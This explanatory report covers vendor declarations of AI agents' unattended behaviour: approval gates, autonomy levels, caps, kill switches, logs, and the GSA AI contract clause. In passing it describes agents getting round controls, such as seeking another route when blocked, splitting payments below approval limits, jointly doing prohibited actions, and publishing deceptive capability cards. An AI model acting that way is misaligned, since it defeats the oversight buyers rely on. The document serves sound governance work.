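# Written Vendor Declarations of What AI Agents Do Without a Human Present

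## What a declaration of unattended behaviour is and why buyers ask for one

A declaration of unattended behaviour is a written statement by an AI agent's vendor of what the agent does, may do or will not do while nobody is checking its actions. These statements appear in procurement contracts, in the documents that AI developers publish about their systems, and in signed assurances. Buyers, including government agencies, have begun to ask for them because AI systems now send messages and change records, which used to require an employee.

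### The agent and the companies behind it

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions through software tools, not only by producing text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides such a system into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model is a large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, which on its own turns text into more text. The harness is the software that converts the model's output into actions and passes the results back. The scaffold supplies tools and services, such as a connection to a mailbox. Together they run in a loop, planning a step, taking it and observing the result before planning the next.

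The harness is also where a vendor can put an approval gate, a point at which the agent must stop until a person approves. Whether an agent pauses before paying an invoice therefore depends heavily on ordinary software and its settings, and a document about the model alone cannot establish whether it will. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) warn that regulators and buyers risk false assurance from model-only documentation.

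Often one company makes an agent's model and another makes the rest of the agent. Nearly all the agents in the Index ran on model families from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. HubSpot's Breeze agents, which automate business workflows, ran only on OpenAI models. OpenAI is therefore the model developer. HubSpot is the vendor, meaning the company that sells or licenses the agent, whether or not it made the model. It is also an integrator, a vendor that builds its product on another company's model. The firm that uses Breeze on its customer records is the buyer. The buyer also shapes the agent by filling in the prompt templates and setting the permissions. The agent's tools and permissions together determine its action space, meaning everything it can reach and change.

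### What counts as unattended

Suppose a furniture retailer connects an agent to its customer inbox, order database and refund system. At 2:10 a.m., a customer emails to say that a table arrived cracked. The email triggers the agent, which looks up the order, accepts the complaint, refunds $340 and sends an apology. No employee sees any of this until 8 a.m. The refund happened in unattended operation, meaning a period in which the agent acts and no person reviews or approves the action before it takes effect.

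An agent runs unattended when no person takes part in the task, whatever the time of day. If the agent had prepared the refund and left it in a queue for a clerk to release, the payment would have gone through an approval gate even though the office was empty. An agent can also run unattended at noon while a person sits at the screen. Staufer and colleagues found that two browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no way to take part once a task had begun. The night-time case is also common in business software. Six of the 30 agents, including Microsoft Copilot Studio, could start on an event such as a new email and carry out the task with no human involved.

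The Index also grades agents by autonomy level, from L1, where the user directs the work and makes the decisions, to L5, where the user only observes. One product can span several levels, so a vendor that rates its product "at L3" tells a buyer little about what it does unattended. ChatGPT Agent ranged from L2 to L4. Breeze was at L1 to L3 while a user was designing a workflow and at L5 once automatic triggers took over.

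A good demonstration is also less valuable when an agent runs unattended. Reid and colleagues separate capability, which is success under given conditions, from reliability, which is consistent success across repeated trials. They note that language models can react to small changes of wording and lose track of a task over long contexts. Suppose the retailer's agent handles 99 complaints in 100 correctly, and 200 complaints arrive overnight after a bad delivery. The agent would make 200 × 0.01 = 2 mistakes on average. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. They probably are not independent, since one misread policy can spoil every similar case. For the same average, that makes nights with mistakes rarer but puts more mistakes in each. If no clerk reviews the agent's decisions, its mistakes go out as payments instead of drafts that the clerk could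 correct.

### The gap in knowledge

The retailer cannot see most of what it would need to predict such a night. The vendor has the test results, the record of failures at other customers and the schedule for replacing models, while the retailer has only a sales demonstration and perhaps a trial. Yet the retailer loses money and possibly a customer when a refund is wrong, and software contracts commonly cap what the vendor owes.

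Rules for public bodies can widen the gap between a buyer's duties and its knowledge of the agent. The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum* calls for government agencies that use agents to have shutdown and recovery mechanisms, such as kill switches and rollback. An agency can hardly plan to roll back an action it does not know the agent can take. The vendor should use the declaration to tell the buyer about such actions before the agent is deployed.

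A vendor may not have the knowledge a buyer wants, though. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent built on an enterprise platform as a joint product, in which the platform company cannot anticipate every setting where a customer will use the agent, and the customer cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. An integrator may lack both kinds of knowledge. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of firms that sell to the US federal government, raised this problem in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), addressed to the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges much of that government's purchasing. The Coalition objected that most contractors merely integrate or use AI and cannot compel disclosure of the intermediate steps the draft clause called for. Its members have an obvious interest in lighter duties, but the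 difficulty is real, because a vendor can truthfully declare only what it knows or can find out.

Vendors and buyers can also want different things from a written declaration. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied a form that vendors complete for the GovAI Coalition, a group of US public agencies. They found that vendors used the form to showcase their products, while agencies needed it for due diligence. Asking a vendor for a written statement is therefore not enough to give buyers the information they need. The statement's usefulness depends largely on what kind of document the vendor writes and whether anyone can hold the vendor to it.

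### Four kinds of document, and a list of parts

Take one sentence: "The agent does not issue a refund above $100 without a person's approval." Its force depends on where it stands.

A system card is a document in which a developer describes an AI system and its tests, risks and safeguards. A statement in the card about unattended behaviour describes how the agent worked when the developer wrote the card. An update a month later may make the statement untrue without anyone breaking a promise.

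In a contract, the same words are a promise about how the agent will behave throughout the term, including after updates. If the agent sends the money anyway, the buyer has a claim.

An attestation is a declaration that a responsible person signs to vouch that it is true. Its content may be identical to the system card's, but the signature makes a particular person answerable for it.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. In a safety case, the refund sentence would be a claim that needs support. The vendor might argue that the refund system rejects any request above $100 that lacks an approval code, that testers sent it thousands of such requests and none got through, and that the agent has no other route to the money. A reader can then challenge the reasoning, for instance by pointing out that an agent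 could issue four refunds of $90.

In practice, documents mix these kinds. Attaching a system card to a contract, for example, can turn a description into a promise. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), contractors show compliance with GSA's final clause on AI purchases partly through attestations from subcontractors.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) often accompanies such documents. It is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software and does not describe how the software behaves. SPDX, a Linux Foundation project that maintains a standard format for these lists, has a version for AI, which SPDX's *Areas of Interest* describes as a documented list of the software components and dependencies associated with an AI system. For the retailer's agent, the list might name the model and the library that connects to the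 refund system, but it would not cover when refunds go out. It helps the buyer indirectly, because if the model on the list has changed, last year's description needs to be checked again.

### Informative, verifiable, enforceable

A statement is informative if it changes what a reader expects of the agent, verifiable if someone other than the vendor can check it, and enforceable if a false one has consequences. A statement can easily have some of these qualities without the others.

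A vendor's statement can be informative, verifiable or enforceable without being all three. "In our trials the agent wrote to the wrong customer in 3 runs out of 10,000" is informative, since few buyers would have guessed the figure, but nobody else can verify it if the vendor keeps the trial records private. "The agent can read incoming email", in the brochure for an email agent, is easy to verify but uninformative. "The agent asks before it deletes a file" is informative and takes five minutes to test, but it is unenforceable on a web page whose terms let the vendor change anything without notice. A warranty of compliance with all applicable law is enforceable, but the buyer learns almost nothing from it about what the agent does unattended.

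"The agent acts responsibly" fails all three tests. No vendor would write the opposite, so the sentence doesn't change what anyone expects. Buyer and vendor can always disagree about what "responsibly" covers, so no log entry could clearly prove the sentence false. Without that proof, the buyer will struggle to hold anyone liable. The refund sentence does much better if it is written into a contract with a remedy attached, because the buyer can test it by requesting a refund of $101.

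### How directly anyone asks

Existing instruments mostly address unattended behaviour indirectly. The draft clause in GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required contractors to provide a means of human oversight, summaries of an agent's intermediate steps and, on request, documents on its "decision-making processes, logic, and operational parameters". It would not have required them to state which actions take effect without anyone's approval. The final clause, effective from 19 October 2026, applies to agentic systems by name. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, by the technology writer Zava (2026), says the contractor must summarise whatever intermediate actions the system records. A buyer can learn from this summary what the agent did, but not beforehand what it may do. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will,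 2026) notes that contractors must also report, within seven days, any material change that weakens behavioural constraints. That notice is far more useful to a buyer who already has a written list of the constraints.

The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems*, the form that Kuehnert and colleagues studied, comes somewhat closer to covering unattended behaviour. It asks vendors to list each function separately and to describe all the options and default settings for configurable features. Sacramento County's version, the *AI FactSheet*, also asks how the user can monitor performance in the deployment environment. An approval gate that the buyer can switch on or off is a configurable feature, so a careful vendor would mention it. But even a true answer could mislead. According to the Index, Breeze required approval for actions by default, while automatically triggered agents could operate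 without approval in background workflows. A vendor could correctly write "Approval required by default" on the form, and a retailer who read it would expect overnight refunds to wait until someone approved them in the morning.

Other guidance addresses the organisation that deploys the agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, covers setting limits and permissions for agents and allocating responsibilities within and outside the organisation. The Australian addendum also places its duties on the agency. In both cases, the deployer has to get the facts from the vendor by some other means.

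Researchers have asked about unattended behaviour more directly than most buyers have. Staufer and colleagues recorded autonomy levels, approval requirements, monitoring and emergency stops for each of their 30 agents. But they filled in the entries themselves from public material, and they found nothing for more than half of the safety-related entries. Developers gave substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. Entries compiled by outsiders are useful to a buyer, but they don't commit the company to anything.

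Many public contracts probably do not get even this far. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analysed state AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah and found that 77% of their provisions were boilerplate and 5.3% addressed transparency. The analysis covers AI purchases generally, so it is only indirect evidence about agents.

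A buyer who wants to know what an agent does overnight with no one present must therefore piece the answer together from several sources. The default settings may be in a FactSheet and the approval rules in a system card, if there is one. The triggers and permissions are in the buyer's own configuration, and the logs cover only previous nights. These sources can come from different companies and describe different versions of the agent, and the buyer alone has to check whether they are still consistent.

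## What a useful declaration has to say

A useful declaration describes one agent, in one configuration, in a single document, and is precise enough for someone to prove it wrong. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), from the non-profit MLCommons, offers one of the most complete templates. Its proposed profile records how much an agent does alone, the setting it works in, the actions it may and may not take, and the controls around it. The draft is for financial firms, but most of its fields would suit any buyer.

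They want the firm that deploys the agent to issue the profile, because that firm controls the settings and credentials. A vendor can still list the settings its statement depends on and ask the buyer to confirm them.

### The fields

A company that buys an agent to pay its supplier invoices overnight first needs to know what starts the agent, which could be a schedule, a new email in the invoices mailbox or a call from another program. If the vendor leaves this out, the company may not realise that anyone who can email the mailbox can start the agent, including a fraudster with a forged invoice.

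For the action space, Hsu and colleagues ask for lists of permitted and prohibited actions. They sort actions into twelve classes, roughly by how hard each is to undo. Reading a file is the mildest. Moving funds is irreversible, and changing access permissions or creating new agents can increase what the agent can do later. A vendor that lists only features will omit anything else the agent's credentials allow. For example, if the invoice agent can edit supplier records, it could copy a new bank account number from a forged email and pay a genuine invoice to a thief.

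The vendor should also state whose permissions the agent uses. Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, interviewed ten AI governance practitioners and other experts. One, who worked in healthcare, explained that an employee with access to patient records could build an agent and share it with a colleague without access, who could then see the records through the agent.

For each approval gate, the buyer needs to know which actions need approval, who can give it, what that person sees and what happens if nobody answers. "Sensitive actions require approval" is too vague because it could describe very different gates. Staufer and colleagues found that some command-line agents asked before editing files, while some browser agents asked only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. And if a request that nobody answers by midnight counts as approved, the agent can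 act overnight without human review.

An approval gate can also weaken with use. Hsu and colleagues would check how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject what the agent proposes. If they found reflexive approval in the logs, they would grade the agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest. Although the vendor can't promise attentive reviewers, it can commit to showing the payee and the amount on the approval screen.

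The vendor needs to state caps on the total value and number of payments, and on how long the agent may run. A limit on each payment does not limit the total. If the agent can pay invoices of up to $5,000 without approval and 300 arrive overnight, it could send out $1.5 million before anyone wakes up. Without a time limit, an agent stuck on one invoice may keep retrying until morning and run up computing charges.

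Those caps offer little protection if the agent can create other agents. If each copy got its own $60,000 allowance, ten copies could spend $600,000. Hsu and colleagues also warn that agents can jointly do something none of them is allowed to do alone, with one retrieving the data, another preparing a transaction and a third submitting it. A buyer who doesn't know how the agent can delegate can't tell whether a prohibited action is actually prevented.

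When agents are blocked or uncertain, some stop or ask for help, while others skip the item or look for another way. Looking for another way suits a research agent that meets a paywalled article. For the invoice agent, it could mean resending a payment through a second bank connection after a timeout, which would pay the supplier twice if the first payment had gone through. The vendor should describe what the agent does in the cases it can foresee and name a safe state for the rest. For the invoice agent, the safe state is to leave the invoice unpaid in a queue.

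A declaration should tell employees in advance how to stop the agent, how quickly it stops and what happens to unfinished work. In the Index, 20 of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, and 4 that ran autonomously had none. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. The declaration should therefore say whether stopping one agent also stops others, so that an employee who stops the invoice agent because of duplicate payments doesn't unexpectedly shut down customer service.

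Without a good log, nobody can check later whether the declaration's other statements were true. The vendor should list which events the system records, how long it keeps the records and who can alter them. A log that includes payments but not refused attempts won't show the buyer that the agent tried to pay a $40,000 invoice without approval. Retention matters because a supplier may complain about a missing payment months later.

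The last field is the version. Without it, a vendor could replace the model in March and leave the buyer relying on tests from January. Hsu and colleagues tie each profile to the model version, the harness and its settings, the tools, the credentials, the operating environment, the accountable owner and a date, and they list changes that void it. In their two worked examples, the profile lasts one month or until a material change.

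### "Cannot", "is designed not to" and "did not in tests"

A vendor that wants to reassure a buyer about suppliers' bank details could write that the agent cannot change them, that it is designed not to change them, or that it did not change them in 1,000 tests. These claims need different evidence, though a hurried buyer may read them all as the same promise.

"Cannot" should mean that something outside the model blocks the action. The agent's login might lack permission to edit supplier records, or the agent might have no tool for doing so. As evidence, the vendor can supply the permission settings, a list of every account and tool the agent can use, and the names of the people who can change them. The list has to be complete, because one overlooked administrator password would make the claim false. Hsu and colleagues compare documents with the running system because a policy may specify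 read-only access while the credential allows writing.

An instruction to the model does not justify a vendor's claim that an agent "cannot" do something. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model instructed to act as a research analyst, which may still be able to construct a trading order. The paper concludes that such instructions can steer behaviour but do not, on their own, set enforceable limits.

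"Is designed not to" describes what the vendor intended. The evidence for this claim is the instructions, training or product design that should produce the behaviour, along with proof that the version on sale includes them. This is a weaker claim, but vendors can't avoid making it. For example, no permission setting can separate a genuine invoice from a good forgery, so the vendor can only build the agent to look for signs of fraud. The buyer then needs to know how often that works.

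A useful declaration has to report the vendor's test results, including the number of tests, how the vendor chose the cases, which version it tested, what counted as a failure and how many failures occurred. An agent that passes every test can still fail in use. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *N* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*N*. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*N*. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the vendor can claim with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. For an agent that handles 200 invoices a night, a rate of 0.3% would mean about three failures in a working week. The calculation also assumes that real invoices resemble the test invoices, which is false when a fraudster deliberately sends ones that don't.

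Buyers have good reason to press vendors to declare that an agent "cannot" take an action wherever withholding a permission would prevent it. A new model can change a measured failure rate overnight, but it doesn't give the agent permissions it lacked. Elsayed and Jones also surveyed 370 executives involved in AI governance, and 80.2% rated automated safeguards that block rule-breaking agents as critical or highly critical. But a "cannot" often depends on the buyer's own systems, and the vendor can then offer it only on condition that the buyer keeps certain settings.

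### Why an autonomy level is not enough

A vendor might prefer to give a single grade. The five levels in the Index come from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which names each level after the user's role.

| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds | Control the user must have |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and directs, and the agent helps on request | Starting or approving each action |
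| L2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can edit the agent's work | Taking over from the agent and handing work back |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent does most of the planning and work but asks for the user's expertise and preferences | Giving detailed feedback |
| L4 | Approver | The agent involves the user only when it is stuck or needs approval | Approving consequential actions and choosing which ones need it |
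| L5 | Observer | The agent makes every decision, and the user can read the activity logs | An emergency off switch |

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent still has little autonomy if it must consult the user before each action.

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" proposes that an outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit, issue autonomy certificates. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent operates at a given level of autonomy and no higher. The outside body would run its own private tests, then certify the agent's maximum level in a stated environment. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, which the developer would then have to renew. The buyer would have a claim checked by someone other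 than the vendor.

A single grade would still leave out important details, as it does for ChatGPT Agent and Breeze. Suppose the invoice agent pays invoices of up to $5,000 alone (L5) and waits for approval above that (L4). A certificate showing only the agent's highest level would read "L5" and omit the $5,000 threshold, which the buyer needs far more than the grade.

The autonomy level also doesn't cover what the agent can access. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent running constantly in the background with only a calculator is highly autonomous but can do very little. Judging by actions alone, Hsu and colleagues consider a fully autonomous read-only agent less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adds a separate scale for an agent's capacity to act, and treats high autonomy as viable even under strict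 compliance rules if the agent cannot alter official records.

A vendor that writes only "level 4" could mean two different things. At L4 in Feng and colleagues' scheme, a person approves consequential actions, while at T4, the top of Hsu and colleagues' scale, nobody approves actions as they happen. Levels work better as a summary, with one for each task beside the detailed fields. A buyer who sees L5 would then know that an off switch may be the only control over that task.

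### A precedent from self-driving cars

Makers of self-driving vehicles already have to state in writing where their vehicles may drive themselves, which they call the operational design domain. The California Code of Regulations defines this as the specific domain in which an automated system is designed to operate properly, including the geographic area, type of road and speed range.

California finalised stricter rules on 28 April 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order to Adopt* requires a manufacturer to identify the domain in which its vehicles can drive autonomously and certify that they are "designed to be incapable of operating in the autonomous mode" outside it. Before deploying most kinds of vehicle, the manufacturer must complete at least 50,000 autonomous test miles on public roads throughout the domain. The draft UN regulation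 described in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also emphasises defining the domain, and UN News (2026) reported that vehicles must record safety-relevant data for oversight.

California's rules also cover vehicles that cannot continue. A "minimal risk condition" is a low-risk state that a vehicle enters automatically if its driving system fails or a human driver does not respond to a request to take over. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) gives the example of a heavy truck that police divert onto a detour. If the detour is outside the truck's domain, the truck may have to enter a minimal risk condition.

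The vendor of the invoice agent could borrow most of this. The domain might be invoices in US dollars that come from approved suppliers and match a purchase order. The minimal risk condition would be leaving the invoice unpaid in the queue. The vendor would test the agent throughout the domain and get the buyer to block payments outside it.

The comparison weakens as an agent's work becomes more open-ended. A car can check its position against a map and measure its speed, but an agent often has to judge from text whether it is still inside its domain, and a fraudster can write that text to mislead it. A car also has few possible actions, mainly steering, accelerating and braking, while an agent that can browse the web and run code can combine steps in ways that nobody listed. Hsu and colleagues borrowed the idea of a domain from driving, but they made it only one of four parts of their profile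 because agents can take a much wider range of actions.

The conditions around an agent can also change faster than its documentation is updated. A buyer can connect it to a new system in an afternoon, or suppliers may gradually adopt an invoice format that the vendor never tested. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) treats later safety guarantees as invalid once a system acts outside its certified domain. According to the paper, keeping guarantees reliable when real conditions drift from the certified ones is an open problem.

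The precedent fits an invoice agent with a few fixed tools fairly well. For a general office assistant with a browser, the vendor probably can't describe a domain that is both accurate and narrow, but it can still list the systems the assistant has no permission to enter.

### Declarations that software can read

A company with hundreds of agents can't reread every declaration whenever something changes. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a structured file that accompanies an agent and sets out its rules, logging requirements and other conditions in ten sections. Each rule specifies an actor, an action, a resource and a condition, and either allows the action, denies it or escalates it to a person.

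One example is a bank's payments agent. It may make a payment of up to 2,000 if the customer has passed identity checks, the payee is not new and several risk checks find no problems. A payment of 1,000 or more to a new payee goes to a person. A match with a sanctions list blocks the payment.

Rules in this form make gaps easier to find. None of the three payment rules that Mavračić prints covers a low-risk payment of 3,000 to a familiar payee. It is too large for the "allow" rule, and neither of the other two applies. The result would depend on some other rule or on a default, and a buyer would want to know which.

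A validation program can reject a card that lacks a section or has an expiry date before its start date, and ordinary software tools can show what changed between two versions. Neither can establish that the agent follows the rules, because that depends on what applies them. The vendor can write that the agent "cannot" make forbidden payments if a payment gateway reads the card and blocks them, but only that it "is designed not to" if the agent reads the card and complies by itself. Mavračić allows for both arrangements.

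The term "agent card" has two meanings. Elsayed and Jones, of the AI governance company Credo AI, propose a label for a company's internal list of agents. It would show each agent's owner, connected tools, expected behaviour and autonomy level, with evidence that the agent has only the permissions it needs. They suggest that governance software fill in the card from the agent's actual permissions, which would help keep it accurate. Credo AI would presumably benefit from demand for such software, but automatic entries would still be useful to buyers.

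The other kind of agent card belongs to Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol that lets agents from different organisations exchange work. An agent's server publishes the card so that other agents can find the agent and send it tasks. The card lists the agent's skills, described in free text, and its security requirements. A digital signature can show that the card is authentic, but *We Have All the Cards* (2026) warns that a correctly signed card may still contain deceptive claims about what the agent can do. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the protocol also allows unsigned cards and leaves the legal relationship between the organisations to other documents. A buyer therefore has reason to treat the claims in an A2A card as advertising.

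### A sample declaration

The vendor of the invoice agent might write:

1. This declaration covers release 3.2 of the agent, the model version named in the annex and the buyer's settings of 1 December 2026. It lapses if any of these changes.
2. The agent starts at 10 p.m. on working days and stops by 4 a.m. Nothing else can start it.
3. It can read invoices, purchase orders and supplier records, and it can pay approved suppliers. It cannot add a supplier or change bank details.
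4. No invoice above $5,000 is paid without approval by a named employee.
5. Without approval, the agent cannot pay more than 200 invoices or $60,000 in one night.
6. It cannot create other agents or pass work to them.
7. If an invoice does not match its purchase order, or a payment fails, the agent is designed to leave the invoice in a queue for the morning. In 2,000 tests with mismatched invoices, it paid 4.
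8. The duty manager can stop the agent by revoking its payment credential, which takes effect within one minute. This does not recall payments already sent.
9. The payment system logs every payment, refused attempt and approval for seven years. The agent cannot alter the log.
10. Permissions outside the model enforce lines 3 to 6, and the agent cannot change them.
11. The vendor has not tested the agent on forged invoices.

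The value of line 4 depends on details that belong in the annex. A supplier could avoid the limit, as with the retailer's refund limit, by splitting a $9,000 bill into two invoices of $4,500. Line 5 would limit the damage but wouldn't prevent the splitting. Each approval also has to apply to a particular supplier, amount and bank account, or someone could change the account number after the employee had approved the payment. "Named employee" should rule out a shared login or a second agent acting as the approver. Together with line 10, line 4 amounts to a claim that the agent "cannot" make a payment above the limit without approval, so one unapproved payment of $5,001 would prove it false.

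Line 7 combines a statement of intent with a measured failure rate of 4 in 2,000, or 0.2%. If 20 mismatched invoices arrived each night, the agent would wrongly pay one about every 25 nights. Line 4 limits the loss from each mistake to $5,000 unless an employee had approved the payment. The buyer can compare that loss with the cost of having a clerk look for mismatches before the agent starts.

Most vendors would probably rather leave out line 11. Hsu and colleagues label the basis for every important field in their profile, and the labels include "measured" and "absent". Forged invoices are an obvious risk for this agent, so a buyer who reads line 11 could ask for tests before signing, or insist on a threshold well below $5,000 until the vendor has test results.

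## Procurement contracts that require vendors to describe their agents

The vendor of the invoice agent has little reason to admit that nobody has tested it on forged invoices, unless a customer makes the admission a condition of the sale. A large buyer can set conditions for many vendors at once by putting the same clause in all its contracts. GSA used this power in 2026 through clause 552.239-7001, which took effect on 19 October after two public drafts. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, GSA intended the clause for its government-wide contracts, which federal agencies order from. A company that sells agents to the federal government is therefore likely to encounter the clause.

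### What the March draft would have required

GSA's March draft would have required contractors to disclose, within 30 days of award, every AI system they used on a contract. An agency would have learned that a contractor used an invoice agent, for example, but not what the agent did without a human present. The disclosure would usually have come after signing, though a contracting officer could have asked for it sooner.

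The paragraph on human oversight came closer to covering unattended behaviour. It required an agentic system to summarise its intermediate actions and decision points, which model it chose and why, and the sources it retrieved. The choice of model matters because some services send easy requests to a cheaper model and hard ones to a stronger one. If the vendor of the invoice agent tested only the stronger model, the agent's failure rate of 4 in 2,000 may not hold for invoices that the cheaper model handles.

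These summaries cover only past actions, so the agency would have depended on documents for advance information. The draft required contractors to supply, on request, material on a system's decision logic, operational parameters, known limitations and performance. "Operational parameters" could well include a $5,000 approval threshold. However, the requirement covered only "existing commercial documentation or disclosures", so a vendor that had never written down its approval rules could argue that it had nothing to supply.

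The testing rights would have partly made up for missing documents. The government could run its own automated tests at any time on the system as its staff actually used it, and contractors had to supply the tools. It could also keep its test cases secret, making it harder for a vendor to tune an agent to pass them.

One term would have made some declarations impossible to keep. The draft barred AI systems from refusing to produce outputs because of a vendor's discretionary policies, and it defined outputs to include an agent's actions. Suppose a vendor declared that, as company policy, its agent never searches employees' messages for signs of fraud. An agency with a lawful reason for the search could have insisted on it, and the clause would have overridden the vendor's terms. The vendor would have had to lift any restriction it had added around the model, but would not have had to retrain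 the model itself. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* reports that GSA dropped this term in June.

### From the June draft to the final text

GSA (2026) published the second draft in June and took comments until 3 August. The title, which had referred to safeguarding AI systems, now referred to safeguarding data within large language model systems. This aim was narrower because an agent can keep every government record confidential and still pay the wrong supplier.

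The June draft also added a trade-secret exception to the documentation duties, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). That exception could let vendors withhold much of what a buyer needs to know about an agent. A vendor might regard its system prompts, fraud checks and failure records as trade secrets, sometimes correctly. But a vendor can usually state what an agent does, such as making payments of up to $5,000 without approval, without revealing to competitors how it works.

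GSA issued the final clause as a "class deviation", which changes the agency's purchasing rules before formal rulemaking. According to Koses (2026), *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, such a deviation lasts until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulation. Contracting officers may add new terms to existing contracts if the contractor gets something of value in return.

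The table compares the March draft with the final clause, as Will, Zava and Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* describes them.

| Subject | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| List of AI systems | Due within 30 days of award | Not mentioned by Will or Zava |
| Intermediate steps | The system must summarise them | The contractor must provide a summary, as far as the system performs and records the steps |
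| Decision logic and operational parameters | Existing documents due on request | Not mentioned by Will or Zava |
| Government tests | Allowed at any time, with tools from the contractor | Allowed, with the contractor's best efforts to provide tools |
| Weaker safeguards | Notice within seven days of identifying the change | The same deadline |
| Replacement of a model | Reasonable efforts to give 30 or 15 days' access to the successor | The same periods, with a separate rule for models that a third party retires |
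| Suspension | Until the contractor resolves performance problems | At any time |
| 72-hour notice | For security incidents | For material violations of the clause |

The 30-day list and the decision-logic documents are the two items most like a declaration, and whether GSA kept them is the least clear. Will and Zava mention neither, but each covers only selected parts of a long clause, so this is weak evidence that GSA dropped either duty. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reports that agencies can still request documentation and testing methods related to "unbiased AI principles", a federal policy on ideological neutrality in AI models. Those documents would help an agency judge a chatbot's answers, but the agency would learn little from them about an agent's payments.

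The final clause also leaves out many agents that affect the government indirectly. It applies when an agency buys a system that handles government data and has a language model as a material feature. It generally does not apply to a contractor's internal tools. If a contractor uses its own agent to prepare its bills to an agency, the agency would normally have no right under the clause to learn how that agent works, even though the agency pays for the agent's mistakes.

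### What the final clause tells an agency about an agent

An agency gets most of its information about an agent's behaviour from the summary of intermediate steps. According to Zava, the summary must cover recorded actions, model routing and retrieval sources, and must be available to the agency through a documented software interface. The clause describes the summary as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

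For most questions about unattended behaviour, a record of what an agent did is more useful than the model's explanation of why. An agency can compare a recorded payment request with its bank statement, but the model's account of why it paid the invoice may be wrong.

The limit to steps that the system "records" is more troubling, because a vendor with poor logs has less to hand over. If the log leaves out refused payments, even a truthful summary will omit them. The clause partly addresses this by requiring the contractor to make best efforts to develop any required capability that does not exist at award, and to provide an interim means. An agency may still have to run the agent for months before the full record exists.

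Zava suggests that buyers retrieve one summary during a pilot and check it for omissions. For the invoice agent, a buyer could submit ten ordinary invoices, plus one above the approval limit and one that matches no purchase order. If the summary omits either of the last two, the buyer knows before signing that the log cannot support the vendor's declaration.

The power to suspend an agent at any time is also broader than in the drafts. GSA's June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had dealt with performance problems, so the contractor could have disputed whether a problem existed. An agency can now suspend an agent because it no longer understands what the agent does. But the agency also needs a technical way to stop the agent. If the duty manager cannot revoke the payment credential at 2 a.m., the agency has to wait until the vendor's office opens.

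Contractors must report material violations of the clause within 72 hours, but an agent can act contrary to its vendor's declaration without violating the clause. For example, if the invoice agent pays $40,000 without approval, no government data has leaked and the vendor has not necessarily weakened any safeguard. The vendor may have broken another part of the contract, but the 72-hour deadline would probably not apply. An agency that wants prompt notice of unapproved payments needs to require it in its own order.

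### Who owes what along the supply chain

In the March draft, GSA made the contractor responsible for every company that provided, operated or licensed the AI system. Hayes, Shirley and Timm, of the law firm Burr & Forman, pointed out that this covered companies that were not subcontractors and models the contractor did not control. The June draft had a similar reach. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) describes duties that had to pass down the whole supply chain to developers, operators, integrators and service providers.

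This is the background to the complaint from the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement that integrators cannot compel disclosure of intermediate steps. The complaint is much stronger for some steps than others. Suppose the vendor of the invoice agent sends each invoice to a model on the developer's servers. The model returns a request to pay a supplier, and the vendor's harness carries it out. The vendor can record that request and its result itself. It cannot record how the model arrived at the request, or whether the developer's service passed the invoice to a smaller model on the way. If the developer also runs tools on its own servers, such as a web search, the vendor sees only what the developer chooses to report.

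An integrator therefore has a good excuse for not disclosing the model's reasoning, but usually not for failing to log payments. The final clause limits the summary to what the system performs and records, so it requires roughly what an integrator can deliver.

GSA also changed which companies the clause covers. It removed the definitions of developer, integrator and operator, and tied duties to the handling of government data. Nvidia, which makes AI chips and publishes models, had argued during the summer that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The contractor must still pass the clause on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor an AI system that processes government data. It must use best efforts to vet them, and can use their attestations and a record of its checks to show compliance.

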